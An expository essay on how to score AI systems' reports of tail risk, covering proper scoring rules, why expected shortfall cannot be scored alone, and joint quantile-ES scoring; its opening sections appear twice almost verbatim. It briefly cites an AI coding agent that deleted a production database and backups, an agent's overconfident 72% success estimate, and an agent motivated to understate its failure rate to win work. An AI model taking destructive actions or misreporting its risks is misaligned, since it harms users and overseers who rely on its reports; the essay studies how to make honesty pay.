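# Scoring AI systems' reports of tail risk so that honesty pays

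## What a tail risk report is and how a score can reward honesty

In a tail risk report, a forecaster states how likely rare, bad outcomes are or how much harm they would do. Banks report such numbers to their regulators, and people can ask an AI system for similar numbers about its own work. Once the outcome is known, a score assigns a penalty based on the report and the outcome. Some questions, but not all, have a score that gives the reporter the lowest penalty on average for answering truthfully.

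*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants an AI coding agent to repair a fault in a login service and first asks how likely it is to succeed. Before anyone had written any code, the estimate was 72%, on the grounds that the issue was clear and the fix followed patterns already in the codebase. The patch failed. In the paper's experiments, the agent that gives the estimate runs on the same model as the agent that does the work. Before the work begins, the estimating agent can read the task and search the code, but it cannot change files or run tests.

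Suppose the engineer also asks what the average loss would be over the worst 1% of ways this task could go. A success rate of 72% doesn't answer that, because it doesn't measure how bad the failures could be. Routine tasks occasionally go very badly. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its log of AI incidents, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental management platform's production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

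### Loss, quantile and expected shortfall

The loss L is the harm from one task, period or deployment, expressed as a number that is zero when nothing goes wrong. Losses are positive here, so the bad tail is the upper one; many finance papers use the opposite signs. The failure probability p is the chance that some defined failure occurs, such as a patch that does not fix the fault. If Y equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the mean of Y. A system that reports a 72% chance of success is reporting a failure probability of 0.28.

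For the engineer's second question the whole distribution of L matters. Here is an invented one, with the same 28% chance of failure:

| Outcome | Loss | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patch works | $0 | 0.72 |
| The patch fails and someone redoes it | $500 | 0.275 |
| The agent deletes the production database | $200,000 | 0.005 |

The tail level α is the share of outcomes outside the tail, so α = 0.99 makes the tail the worst 1%. The quantile at level α, called value at risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest amount that L stays at or below with probability at least α. In the table it is $500, because L is at most $500 with probability 0.995. It would still be $500 if losing the database cost $20 million.

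Expected shortfall (ES, also CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes it as an average of quantiles:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_β dβ, with β running from α to 1.

The quantile is $500 for β between 0.99 and 0.995, and $200,000 for β between 0.995 and 1. Each range covers half of the tail, so ES is the average of the two amounts, $100,250.

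Defining ES as the average loss given that the loss reaches the quantile works for smooth distributions but not for those with point masses, which are single values that carry a positive probability. Losses from AI tasks have many point masses, and the largest is usually at zero. In the table, the average of all losses at or above $500 is about $4,060, because it includes every ordinary failed patch. The average of losses strictly above $500 is $200,000. Neither is the average of the worst 1%. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) makes the same point with a bond that loses N with probability p, where p is smaller than the tail share. With the paper's signs converted, the quantile is zero and the conditional average is only Np, while ES is Np/(1 − α).

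The averaged version, ES, has two more properties that a reporter or an auditor would want. First, Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst cases in a sample converges to ES as the sample grows. If the task ran 10,000 times, the worst 100 runs would contain about 50 deletions and 50 ordinary failures, with an average loss near $100,250. Second, they prove that ES changes continuously with the tail level α, whereas the quantile can jump. Moving α from 0.994 to 0.996 raises the quantile from $500 to $200,000 and ES from $166,750 to $200,000.

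### Penalties that make the truth the best report

A scoring function is a penalty computed from a reported number, or pair of numbers, and the outcome that followed. Lower is better. For yes/no events the classic choice dates from 1950, when Brier, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, set out to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. If q is the reported failure probability and y is 1 or 0, the Brier penalty is (q − y)². Its expected value, for a reporter who believes the failure probability is p, is

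E(q − Y)² = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reporter has no control over p(1 − p). The other term is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so reporting a number above or below p raises the expected penalty. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.28 expects a penalty of 0.202 if it reports 0.28, and 0.255 if it reports 0.05 to look more capable.

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln q if the failure happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected penalty is again smallest when q = p. The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than Brier does. Someone who reports a failure probability of exactly zero and then sees a failure receives an infinite penalty, compared with 1 under Brier.

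A simpler penalty, such as the plain distance |q − y|, can reward dishonest reports. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which rises with q whenever p is below one half, so the best report is then zero. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses this as its first example of an improper score. Our reporter with a belief of 0.28 expects a penalty of 0.403 for reporting that belief and 0.28 for claiming that failure is impossible. The fault is easy to miss when looking only at honest reports, because their expected penalty is 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the honest Brier penalty. It does the most damage to tail reports, where nearly every probability of interest is below one half and would be reported as zero.

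The linear rule's counterpart for continuous outcomes, which scores a forecaster by the probability density they placed on the value that occurs, also fails to reward honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution gets a higher expected score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around zero, which assigns no probability to the tails.

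A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that misclassification error, which counts a report below one half as a "no" and gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong call, is proper. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 1% and 40% always receive the same penalty, so a reporter has no reason to distinguish between them. An agent benchmark that only checks whether the agent correctly called success or failure has the same weakness.

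A proper scoring rule takes a whole probability distribution, whereas a scoring function takes a number. The two coincide for a yes/no event, where one number fixes the distribution, but they differ for a dollar loss, and Gneiting keeps separate terms for them. A scoring function is strictly consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or a quantile, if its expected penalty is lowest only at the true value of that quantity for every distribution in a stated class. The quantity is elicitable if a strictly consistent scoring function exists. The class matters because squared error, for example, is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, a condition that very heavy tails can violate.

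Means are elicitable, and there is a complete recipe for their scores. Subject to some smoothness conditions, Gneiting notes (the result is Savage's, from 1971), a scoring function is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

for a convex function φ. If the true mean is μ, reporting x instead adds φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x) to the expected penalty. That is the height of the curve above its own tangent line, which for a strictly convex curve is positive unless x = μ. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the Brier penalty, and φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives the log score.

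Quantiles are also elicitable, using a lopsided version of absolute error as the penalty. At α = 0.99, each dollar by which the loss exceeds the report adds 0.99 to the penalty, and each dollar by which the loss falls short of the report adds 0.01. As the report x rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate P(L ≤ x) − α. In the table above, that rate is −0.27 between $0 and $500 and +0.005 just above $500, so the best report is $500, the true quantile.

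A simulation by Gneiting shows what goes wrong when the score does not match the question. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. One knows the process and reports the true mean each day, another always says 5, and the third always says 0.05. Squared error ranks the informed forecaster first, with an average of 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61. Absolute error puts the one who always says 0.05 marginally ahead of the informed forecaster (0.96 against 0.97), because it rewards reporting the median, which is low for a skewed quantity like this one. If the numbers were losses, the winner would be the reporter who always announces almost no harm. The problem could be worse with AI tasks, because the median loss is zero when most tasks do no damage.

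Calibration, unlike honesty, means that reported probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a probability of 1% occur about 1% of the time. An honest reporter with bad beliefs is badly calibrated, and the 72% in the engineer's case may have been sincere. Calibration is also not enough to make a report useful. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of their 100 tasks. A reporter that gave a failure probability of 0.65 every time would have been calibrated on that set but no help in deciding which tasks to delegate. Its forecasts would lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, or concentration. A strictly proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness. On these tasks, the constant 0.65 receives an average Brier penalty of 0.2275, while a reporter that knew each outcome in advance would receive zero.

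### Three uses of a score, and what they assume

People use the same formulas for three jobs, and it helps to keep these apart.

One use of a score is to reward a reporter. Someone announces the penalty in advance, the reporter answers, and the outcome then determines the reward. It makes sense to talk about honesty here because the reporter has a belief that it could reveal or hide.

Proper scoring rules can also be used to train a model. Frongillo and Waggoner observe in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that these rules are the same as the loss functions of machine learning, where training adjusts a model to lower its average penalty over many examples. Training with the log score is maximum likelihood, the standard method of statistical fitting. The model doesn't need a prior belief, because the target is the frequency in the data. If the score is strictly proper, then with enough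 data and a flexible enough model, the average penalty is lowest when the model reports that frequency.

Forecasters can be ranked by their average penalties, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that these averages are directly comparable only over the same set of cases, since an agent with easier tasks will look better. A common remedy is to rescale each average against a baseline forecast, but this generally yields an improper score even when the original was proper. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so there is no single correct ranking. Suppose the true failure probability is 1%, one agent always reports 0.1% and another always reports 3%. The agent reporting 0.1% ranks higher under the Brier score, with an excess penalty of 0.00008 against 0.0004. The agent reporting 3% ranks higher under the log score,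 with an excess penalty of 0.009 against 0.014. I think the choice of score matters for rare harms because it determines whether understating a risk tenfold is penalised more than overstating it threefold.

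## What a tail risk report is and how a score can reward honesty

A tail risk report is a forecaster's statement of how likely rare, bad outcomes are or how much harm they would do. Banks report such numbers to their regulators, and people can ask an AI system for the same kind of numbers about its own work. Once the outcome is known, a score uses the report and the outcome to calculate a penalty. Only some questions can be scored so that the truthful answer gives the reporter the lowest penalty on average.

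*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants an AI coding agent to repair a fault in a login service and first asks how likely it is to succeed. Before any coding began, the estimate was 72%, on the grounds that the issue was clear and the fix followed patterns already in the codebase. The patch failed. In the paper's experiments, the agent that gives the estimate runs on the same model as the agent that does the work. Before the work starts, the estimating agent can read the task and search the code, but it cannot change files or run tests.

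Suppose the engineer also asks what the average cost would be over the worst 1% of ways this task could go. A success rate of 72% isn't enough to work this out, because it doesn't measure how bad a failure could be. Routine tasks occasionally go very badly. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its log of AI incidents, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted a rental management platform's production database and backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

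### Loss, quantile and expected shortfall

The loss L is the harm from one task, period or deployment, expressed as a number that is zero when nothing goes wrong. This report treats losses as positive, so the bad tail is the upper one; many finance papers use the opposite signs. The failure probability p is the chance that some defined failure occurs, such as a patch that does not fix the fault. If Y equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the mean of Y. If a system reports a 72% chance of success, its reported failure probability is 0.28.

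For the engineer's second question the whole distribution of L matters. Here is an invented one, with the same 28% chance of failure:

| Outcome | Loss | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patch works | $0 | 0.72 |
| The patch fails and someone redoes it | $500 | 0.275 |
| The agent deletes the production database | $200,000 | 0.005 |

The tail level α is the share of outcomes outside the tail, so when α = 0.99, the tail is the worst 1% of outcomes. The quantile at level α, which finance calls value at risk or VaR, is the smallest amount that L stays at or below with probability at least α. In the table it is $500, because L is at most $500 with probability 0.995. It would still be $500 if losing the database cost $20 million.

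Expected shortfall (ES, also CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes it as an average of quantiles:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_β dβ, with β running from α to 1.

The quantile is $500 for β between 0.99 and 0.995, and $200,000 for β between 0.995 and 1. Each range is half of the tail, so ES is the average of the two, $100,250.

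Defining ES as the average loss given that the loss reaches the quantile works for smooth distributions, but it can fail when there are point masses, which are single values that carry a positive probability. Losses from AI tasks have many point masses, and the largest is usually at zero. In the table, the average of all losses at or above $500 is about $4,060, because it includes every ordinary failed patch. The average of losses strictly above $500 is $200,000. Neither is the average of the worst 1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) make the same point in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* with a bond that loses N with probability p, where p is smaller than the tail share, 1 − α. With losses written as positive numbers, the quantile is zero and the conditional average is only Np, while ES is Np/(1 − α).

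The averaged version has two more properties that an auditor would want. First, Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst cases in a sample converges to ES as the sample grows. If the task ran 10,000 times, the worst 100 runs would contain about 50 deletions and 50 ordinary failures, and their average loss would be about $100,250. Second, they prove that ES changes continuously with the tail level α, whereas the quantile can jump. Moving α from 0.994 to 0.996 raises the quantile from $500 to $200,000 and ES from $166,750 to $200,000.

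### Penalties that make the truth the best report

A scoring function is a penalty that depends on a reported number, or pair of numbers, and the outcome that followed. Lower is better. For yes/no events the classic choice dates from 1950, when Brier, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. If q is the reported failure probability and y is 1 or 0, the Brier penalty is (q − y)². Its expected value, for a reporter who believes the failure probability is p, is

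E(q − Y)² = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The reporter has no control over p(1 − p). The other term is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so reporting a probability above or below p raises the expected penalty. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.28 and reports 0.28 expects a penalty of 0.202. Reporting 0.05 instead, to look more capable, raises the expected penalty to 0.255.

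The logarithmic score is −ln q if the failure happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at q = p. The log score differs from the Brier score when q is near 0 or 1. If someone reports a failure probability of exactly zero and the failure happens, the penalty is infinite under the log score and 1 under Brier.

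The plain distance |q − y| is a simpler penalty, but it can reward dishonest reports. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which rises linearly with q whenever p is below one half, so the best report is then zero. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, use this as an example of an improper score. The reporter with a belief of 0.28 expects a penalty of 0.403 for saying so and 0.28 for claiming that failure is impossible. The flaw is easy to miss because it shows only when dishonest reports are checked. An honest reporter expects a penalty of 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the honest Brier penalty. The flaw does the most damage to tail reports, because nearly every probability of interest there is below one half and would be reported as zero.

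The linear rule's counterpart for continuous outcomes scores a forecaster by the probability density placed on the value that occurs, and it also fails to reward honesty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that a forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution can expect a higher score by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around zero, which gives the tails no probability.

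A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief achieves the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The difference matters in practice. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that misclassification error, which treats a report below one half as a "no" and gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong call, is proper. But reports of 1% and 40% always get the same penalty under it, so a reporter has no incentive to distinguish between them. An agent benchmark that only checks whether the agent called success or failure correctly has this weakness.

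A proper scoring rule takes a whole probability distribution as its input, whereas a scoring function takes a single number. The two coincide for a yes/no event, because one number fixes the distribution. They differ for a dollar loss, and Gneiting uses separate terms for them. A scoring function is strictly consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or a quantile, if its expected penalty is lowest only at the true value of that quantity for every distribution in a stated class. The quantity is elicitable if such a function exists. The class matters because squared error, for example, is strictly consistent for the mean when the variance is finite, and a loss with very heavy tails can have infinite variance.

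Means are elicitable, and there is a complete recipe for their scores. Subject to some smoothness conditions, Gneiting notes (the result is Savage's, from 1971), a scoring function is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

for a convex function φ. If the true mean is μ, reporting x instead adds φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x) to the expected penalty. That is the height at μ of the curve above the tangent line drawn at x, which for a strictly convex curve is positive unless x = μ. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the Brier penalty, and φ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives the log score.

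Quantiles are also elicitable, using a lopsided version of absolute error. At α = 0.99, each dollar by which the loss exceeds the report adds 0.99 to the penalty, and each dollar by which it falls short adds 0.01. As the report x rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate P(L ≤ x) − α. In the table above, that rate is −0.27 between $0 and $500 and +0.005 just above $500, so the expected penalty is lowest at $500, the true quantile.

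A simulation by Gneiting shows what goes wrong when the score does not match the question. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. One knows the process and reports the true mean each day, another always says 5, and the third always says 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the second and 7.61 for the third. On absolute error, the third narrowly beats the informed forecaster (0.96 against 0.97), because the best report under absolute error is the median, and the median of this skewed quantity is low. If the values were losses, absolute error would favor the forecaster who always reports almost no harm. The problem could be worse with AI tasks, because the median loss is zero when most tasks do no damage.

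A reporter is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 1% occur about 1% of the time. Calibration differs from honesty, because an honest reporter with bad beliefs is badly calibrated. The 72% in the engineer's case, for example, may have been sincere. A calibrated report can also be unhelpful. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues set it. A reporter that gave a failure probability of 0.65 every time would have been calibrated on that set but wouldn't have helped anyone decide which tasks to delegate. Useful forecasts also need what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. A strictly proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness. On these tasks, the constant 0.65 gets an average Brier penalty of 0.2275, while a reporter that knew each outcome in advance would get zero.

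### Three uses of a score, and what they assume

People use the same scoring formulas to reward a reporter, to train a model and to rank forecasters. The idea of honesty applies mainly to rewards, because there the reporter has a belief it could reveal or hide. The reporter learns the penalty in advance, answers, and is then paid according to the outcome.

Training a model with a proper scoring rule does not require the model to hold a prior belief. Frongillo and Waggoner observe in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that proper scoring rules are the same objects as the loss functions of machine learning. Training adjusts a model to lower its average penalty over many examples. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the standard method of statistical fitting. Under a strictly proper score, a flexible enough model with enough data gets its lowest average penalty by reporting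 the frequency in the data.

Ranking agents means comparing their average penalties, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that these averages are directly comparable only over the same set of cases, since an agent with easier tasks will look better. A common remedy is to rescale each average against a baseline forecast, but this generally yields an improper score even when the original was proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so there may be no single correct ranking. Suppose the true failure probability is 1%, and one agent always understates it tenfold, at 0.1%, while another always overstates it threefold, at 3%. Under the Brier score, the agent that reports 0.1% does better, with an excess penalty of 0.00008 against 0.0004. Under the log score, the agent that reports 3% does better, with an excess penalty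 of 0.009 against 0.014.

The incentive results for the Brier, log and linear penalties all assume that the reporter picks whichever report has the lowest expected penalty and gains nothing else from what it reports. In a contest with a single prize, the reporter aims to finish first rather than to minimise its average penalty, and Frongillo and Waggoner note that such contests distort the incentive to forecast accurately. An agent that gets the job only by promising a low failure rate has a reason to report a low rate, and the score may not outweigh it. For a model in training, the assumption holds only if the optimisation reduces the penalty and no other part of the reward favours low reports.

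Even where the assumption holds, the engineer's two questions are not equally easy to score. The failure probability is a mean, so the Brier or log score can handle it alone. A yes/no score also works for the probability of an exceedance, an outcome whose loss is above a stated threshold. In the table, the chance of losing more than $10,000 is 0.005. Tail severity is harder to score because ES averages only the losses in the tail, and where the tail begins depends on the distribution that the reporter is describing. Gneiting proved that ES alone is not elicitable over broad classes of distributions. But Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016, as Frongillo and Waggoner recount, that ES and the quantile are jointly elicitable, meaning that a strictly consistent scoring function, or joint score, exists for the pair.

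## Why no score works for expected shortfall alone

Gneiting's negative result relies on a condition that every elicitable quantity must meet. Kent Osband stated this condition in a 1985 doctoral thesis on incentives for cost forecasting, and Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, proves in a few lines that it is necessary.

Suppose an auditor asks for some quantity T, and S(x, L) is a strictly consistent scoring function for it. Take two loss distributions, F₀ and F₁, for which T has the same value t. A reporter who doesn't know which of them applies, and gives F₁ probability p, believes in the mixture F_p = (1 − p)F₀ + pF₁. The expected penalty for reporting x is then

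E_{F_p} S(x, L) = (1 − p) E_{F₀} S(x, L) + p E_{F₁} S(x, L).

Both expectations on the right are lowest at x = t, so their weighted sum is lowest there too. Because S is strictly consistent, the report with the lowest expected penalty is the true value of T for the mixture, so that value must be t. Therefore, if an elicitable quantity has the same value for two distributions, it has that same value for every mixture of them. Statisticians call this property convex level sets, where a level set is all the distributions that share one value of T.

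Means and quantiles pass the test. For example, mixing two distributions with mean 10 gives another with mean 10. The variance fails because a guaranteed loss of 0 and a guaranteed loss of 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 25. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, give the variance as a simple example of a quantity that has no working score on its own but has one when reported with the mean.

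### Two systems with the same expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) fails too. At α = 0.9, the tail is the worst tenth of outcomes. System A always loses 10, so its ES is 10. System B loses 50 with probability 0.02 and otherwise loses nothing. Its tail consists of the 0.02 chance of losing 50 and a 0.08 chance of losing nothing, so its ES is 0.02 × 50 / 0.1, which is also 10.

Now take a forecaster who thinks A and B are equally likely. For this forecaster the loss is 50 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.5, and zero otherwise. The ES is

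(0.01 × 50 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 14.

Any score that makes 10 the best report for both A and B makes 10 at least as good as the honest report of 14 here. If 10 is strictly best for each system, it strictly beats 14. An auditor can move the bad incentive to another case by designing a different score, but can't remove it.

In 100 typical runs of A and 100 of B, two of B's runs lose 50 each. A's worst ten runs lose 100 in total, and so do B's, so these twenty runs lose an average of 10. But when all the runs are pooled, the worst twenty are B's two losses of 50 and eighteen of A's losses of 10. They lose 280 in total, an average of 14. Pooling replaces the eight harmless runs in B's worst ten with runs of A. Pooling doesn't change which runs count toward a mean, because a mean includes every run.

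The example also works further into the tail. At α = 0.99, giving B a 0.002 chance of losing 50 produces the same ES values of 10, 10 and 14. The gap widens if B's loss is rarer and larger. At α = 0.9, giving B a 0.002 chance of losing 500 keeps its ES at 10 but raises the mixture's to 14.9.

Any error in the tempting report also understates the risk. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves that the ES of a mixture is never below the weighted average of its parts' ES. So when two possibilities share an ES, someone unsure between them is tempted to report that number, but the honest figure is the same or higher. Anyone who asks for a separate ES under each of several scenarios and averages the answers makes the same mistake.

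This is consistent with the familiar claim that diversification reduces risk, which is about a different kind of mixing. If the engineer splits a job between the two systems and takes half of each one's loss, the total loss is 30 with probability 0.02 and 5 otherwise, so the ES is 10. If one system will do the whole job and the engineer is unsure which, the ES is 14.

### How far the result reaches

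Gneiting's theorem is that ES is not elicitable relative to any class of distributions that contains all distributions with finitely many possible outcomes, or all finite mixtures of continuous distributions confined to a bounded range. The first condition covers tables like the engineer's. Allowing more kinds of belief wouldn't give an auditor a working score, because a score that worked on the larger class would also have to work on the smaller one.

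The problem also arises with continuous distributions, so the point masses that complicated the definition of ES earlier are not its cause. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives a counterexample with two continuous distributions, each with an ES of zero, whose 50/50 mixture has an ES of 3/16. Some outcomes in this example are gains, but adding 3 to every loss removes them and leaves the 3/16 difference unchanged.

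It was known before Gneiting's work on scoring that a mixture of two distributions can have a higher ES than either one. Weber (2006) reached this fact in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* by asking whether approval decisions stay consistent as information arrives. Suppose a company approves any deployment with an ES of at most 10, and it will learn tomorrow whether it has system A or system B. It will approve either system tomorrow, but today the ES is 14, so the same rule rejects the deployment. Weber's own example mixes a certain loss of zero with a spread-out distribution whose ES is also zero, and the mixture's ES is positive. Ziegel credits Weber with this observation and Gneiting with the result that ES is not elicitable.

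Weber also showed that, under some technical conditions, the rules that avoid such reversals for both approvals and rejections are those that approve a position when the average of some increasing function of its loss stays below a threshold. A limit on value at risk is such a rule. Its function is 1 when the loss exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, so the function's average is the probability of exceeding the limit. No such function exists for a limit on ES.

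Weighting parts of the tail differently doesn't help either. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles in which a worse quantile never gets less weight than a better one. ES gives zero weight to quantiles below α and equal weight to those above it, while the mean weights all quantiles equally. Ziegel showed that the mean is the only elicitable spectral risk measure over any class that includes the two-outcome distributions and their mixtures. Blending ES at 0.9 with ES at 0.99, or with the mean, therefore gives a quantity that also has no score of its own.

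Asking for the worst possible loss doesn't work, although that quantity passes Osband's test: if the worst case is 50 under two distributions, it is 50 under any mixture. Convex level sets are necessary for a score to exist, but they are not enough. Ziegel's argument here uses two beliefs. A reporter who is certain of losing nothing must do strictly better by reporting 0 than 50, so S(0, 0) < S(50, 0). If the reporter instead sees a probability ε of losing 50, however small, the true answer is 50, and that report must have the lower expected penalty:

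(1 − ε)S(50, 0) + εS(50, 50) < (1 − ε)S(0, 0) + εS(0, 50).

As ε shrinks to zero, this forces S(50, 0) to be at most S(0, 0), which contradicts the first requirement. The true answer jumps from 0 to 50 as soon as the disaster becomes possible, but the expected penalty changes only gradually.

One family of tail-sensitive measures, the expectiles, does have a score that rewards honest reports. The score is a lopsided squared error, much as the score for quantiles is a lopsided absolute error. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, confirm that expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that are elicitable. Coherence requires, among other things, that combining two positions never adds risk. However, an expectile doesn't measure what the engineer wants to know.

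### What the tempting scores reward

Under squared error, the obvious score to try, the best report is the mean of the whole distribution, even if the auditor asks for the average loss in the worst 1%. The auditor observes the loss L and penalizes the report x by (x − L)². For A, B and the even mixture, the best reports are 10, 1 and 5.5, while the ES figures are 10, 10 and 14. In the engineer's table, the mean is $1,137.50 and the ES is $100,250, so a reporter who minimizes squared error understates ES by a factor of about 88.

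A natural repair is to count the squared error only when the loss is above some threshold c. Gneiting has a general result for penalties that the auditor multiplies by a weight w(L) depending only on the outcome. For squared error, the best report becomes

E[L w(L)] / E[w(L)].

With a weight of 1 above c and 0 elsewhere, this is the average loss given that the loss exceeds c. It is a good quantity to ask for, but it's generally not ES, as the engineer's table showed.

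For a smooth distribution, the answer would be ES if c were the true quantile. The auditor doesn't know the true quantile but could ask the reporter for it. The reporter would then state a quantile q and an expected shortfall e, and the penalty would be (e − L)² if the loss L exceeds q and zero otherwise. This score fails because a reporter can avoid any penalty by naming a quantile that no loss can exceed. In the engineer's table, the honest pair ($500, $100,250) has an expected penalty of about 50 million squared dollars. Naming $200,000 as the quantile reduces that to zero, whatever e is. If the auditor requires e to be at least q, the reporter can still avoid the penalty by stating a trillion dollars for both.

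The next repair also penalizes a bad quantile, by adding the lopsided absolute error that is strictly consistent for quantiles. This stops the wildest reports but still doesn't make honesty optimal. For a smooth distribution, the added penalty is flat at the true quantile, so exaggerating q slightly adds almost nothing to it. The same exaggeration removes some losses from the squared-error part, and each removed loss near q lowers the total penalty by about (e − q)². The reporter therefore gains by pushing q at least a little above the truth, however heavily the auditor weights the quantile penalty.

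An exponential distribution gives exact numbers. Suppose losses, in millions of dollars, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and let α = 0.99. The true quantile is 4.61 and the true ES is 5.61. For any q, the best e is q + 1, and the squared-error part then has an expected value of exp(−q). If the auditor simply adds the two penalties, the expected total changes with q at the rate

(1 − α) − 2 exp(−q).

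This is zero when exp(−q) = 0.005, half the intended exceedance probability. The best-scoring report is a quantile of 5.30 and an ES of 6.30. The reporter has in effect answered for the worst 0.5% when the auditor asked about the worst 1%.

McNeil and Frey proposed a backtest for financial risk models that examines exceedance residuals, which compare the loss with the reported ES whenever the loss exceeds the reported quantile. This test has the same weakness as a self-chosen threshold, because a reported quantile that is too high to exceed leaves no residuals to examine. Ziegel notes that other researchers have used a statistic of this kind as a score, but it depends on both reported numbers and so is not a scoring function for ES.

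### What is still possible

Anyone can still estimate ES by averaging the worst 1% of many runs. The theorem rules out only a strictly consistent score for ES reported on its own.

The lack of a score for ES alone limits how people can train and compare models. Quantile regression fits a model that predicts a quantile from the features of each case by minimizing the lopsided absolute error over past cases. Ziegel points out that ES has no analogue of this method. No training loss would lead a neural network that outputs only ES to the right number across a broad class of distributions, even with unlimited data. Ziegel says one can still backtest a particular forecasting procedure under fixed model assumptions, but warns against using the test statistics to rank competing procedures. Researchers still disagree about how far ES can be tested without a score of its own.

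To avoid this problem, Ziegel suggests asking for the full distribution, scoring it with a proper scoring rule, and computing ES from it. The forecaster who is unsure between A and B would report a 49% chance of no loss, a 50% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing 50. Under the log score this is strictly the best report, and the auditor can calculate the ES of 14 from it. The counterexample no longer applies because A, B and the mixture each require a different report, whereas 10 was the correct answer for both A and B. But the reporter has to describe the whole distribution, including ordinary outcomes that the auditor may not care about. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that proper scores can differ very little between forecasts whose extreme tails differ greatly.

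A full distribution is also more than the problem requires. The trouble came from pooling two tails that start in different places, A's at its quantile of 10 and B's at 0. Among distributions that share the same quantile, ES is elicitable, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* notes. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) calls this conditional elicitability and establishes it for continuous distributions with finite means. Conditional elicitability doesn't by itself guarantee a score for a reporter who has to supply both the quantile and ES, as the failed repairs above show, but a correctly built joint score does exist.

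## Scoring expected shortfall together with a quantile

ES and a quantile can be scored together because ES is the lowest cost in a budgeting problem, and the quantile is the budget that achieves it. The formula that expresses ES this way is named after the optimization researchers R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev. Frongillo and Kash derive the joint scores for ES from it in *On Elicitation Complexity*.

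### Expected shortfall as the cost of a reserve

Suppose the engineer sets aside v dollars before a task runs. Each dollar in the reserve costs one dollar, and each dollar of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/(1 − α) dollars, which is ten dollars at α = 0.9. Write (L − v)+ for the part of the loss above v, or zero if the reserve covers everything. The expected cost is then

H(v) = v + E[(L − v)+]/(1 − α).

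Adding a dollar to the reserve costs a dollar and saves P(L > v)/(1 − α) dollars on average. This lowers the expected total cost as long as the chance of a loss above v is more than 1 − α, so the cheapest reserve is the quantile. At the quantile, the second term of H is the average excess over the quantile across the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Adding the quantile gives the average loss in the tail, which is ES. This holds even if the distribution has a point mass at the quantile, because an outcome exactly at the quantile has no excess.

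The earlier forecaster can't tell whether the job will go to system A, which is certain to lose 10, or system B, which has a 0.02 chance of losing 50. At α = 0.9, the expected cost is 55 with no reserve, 14 with a reserve of 10, and 23 with a reserve of 20. The cost is lowest at a reserve of 10, so the quantile is 10 and the ES is 14.

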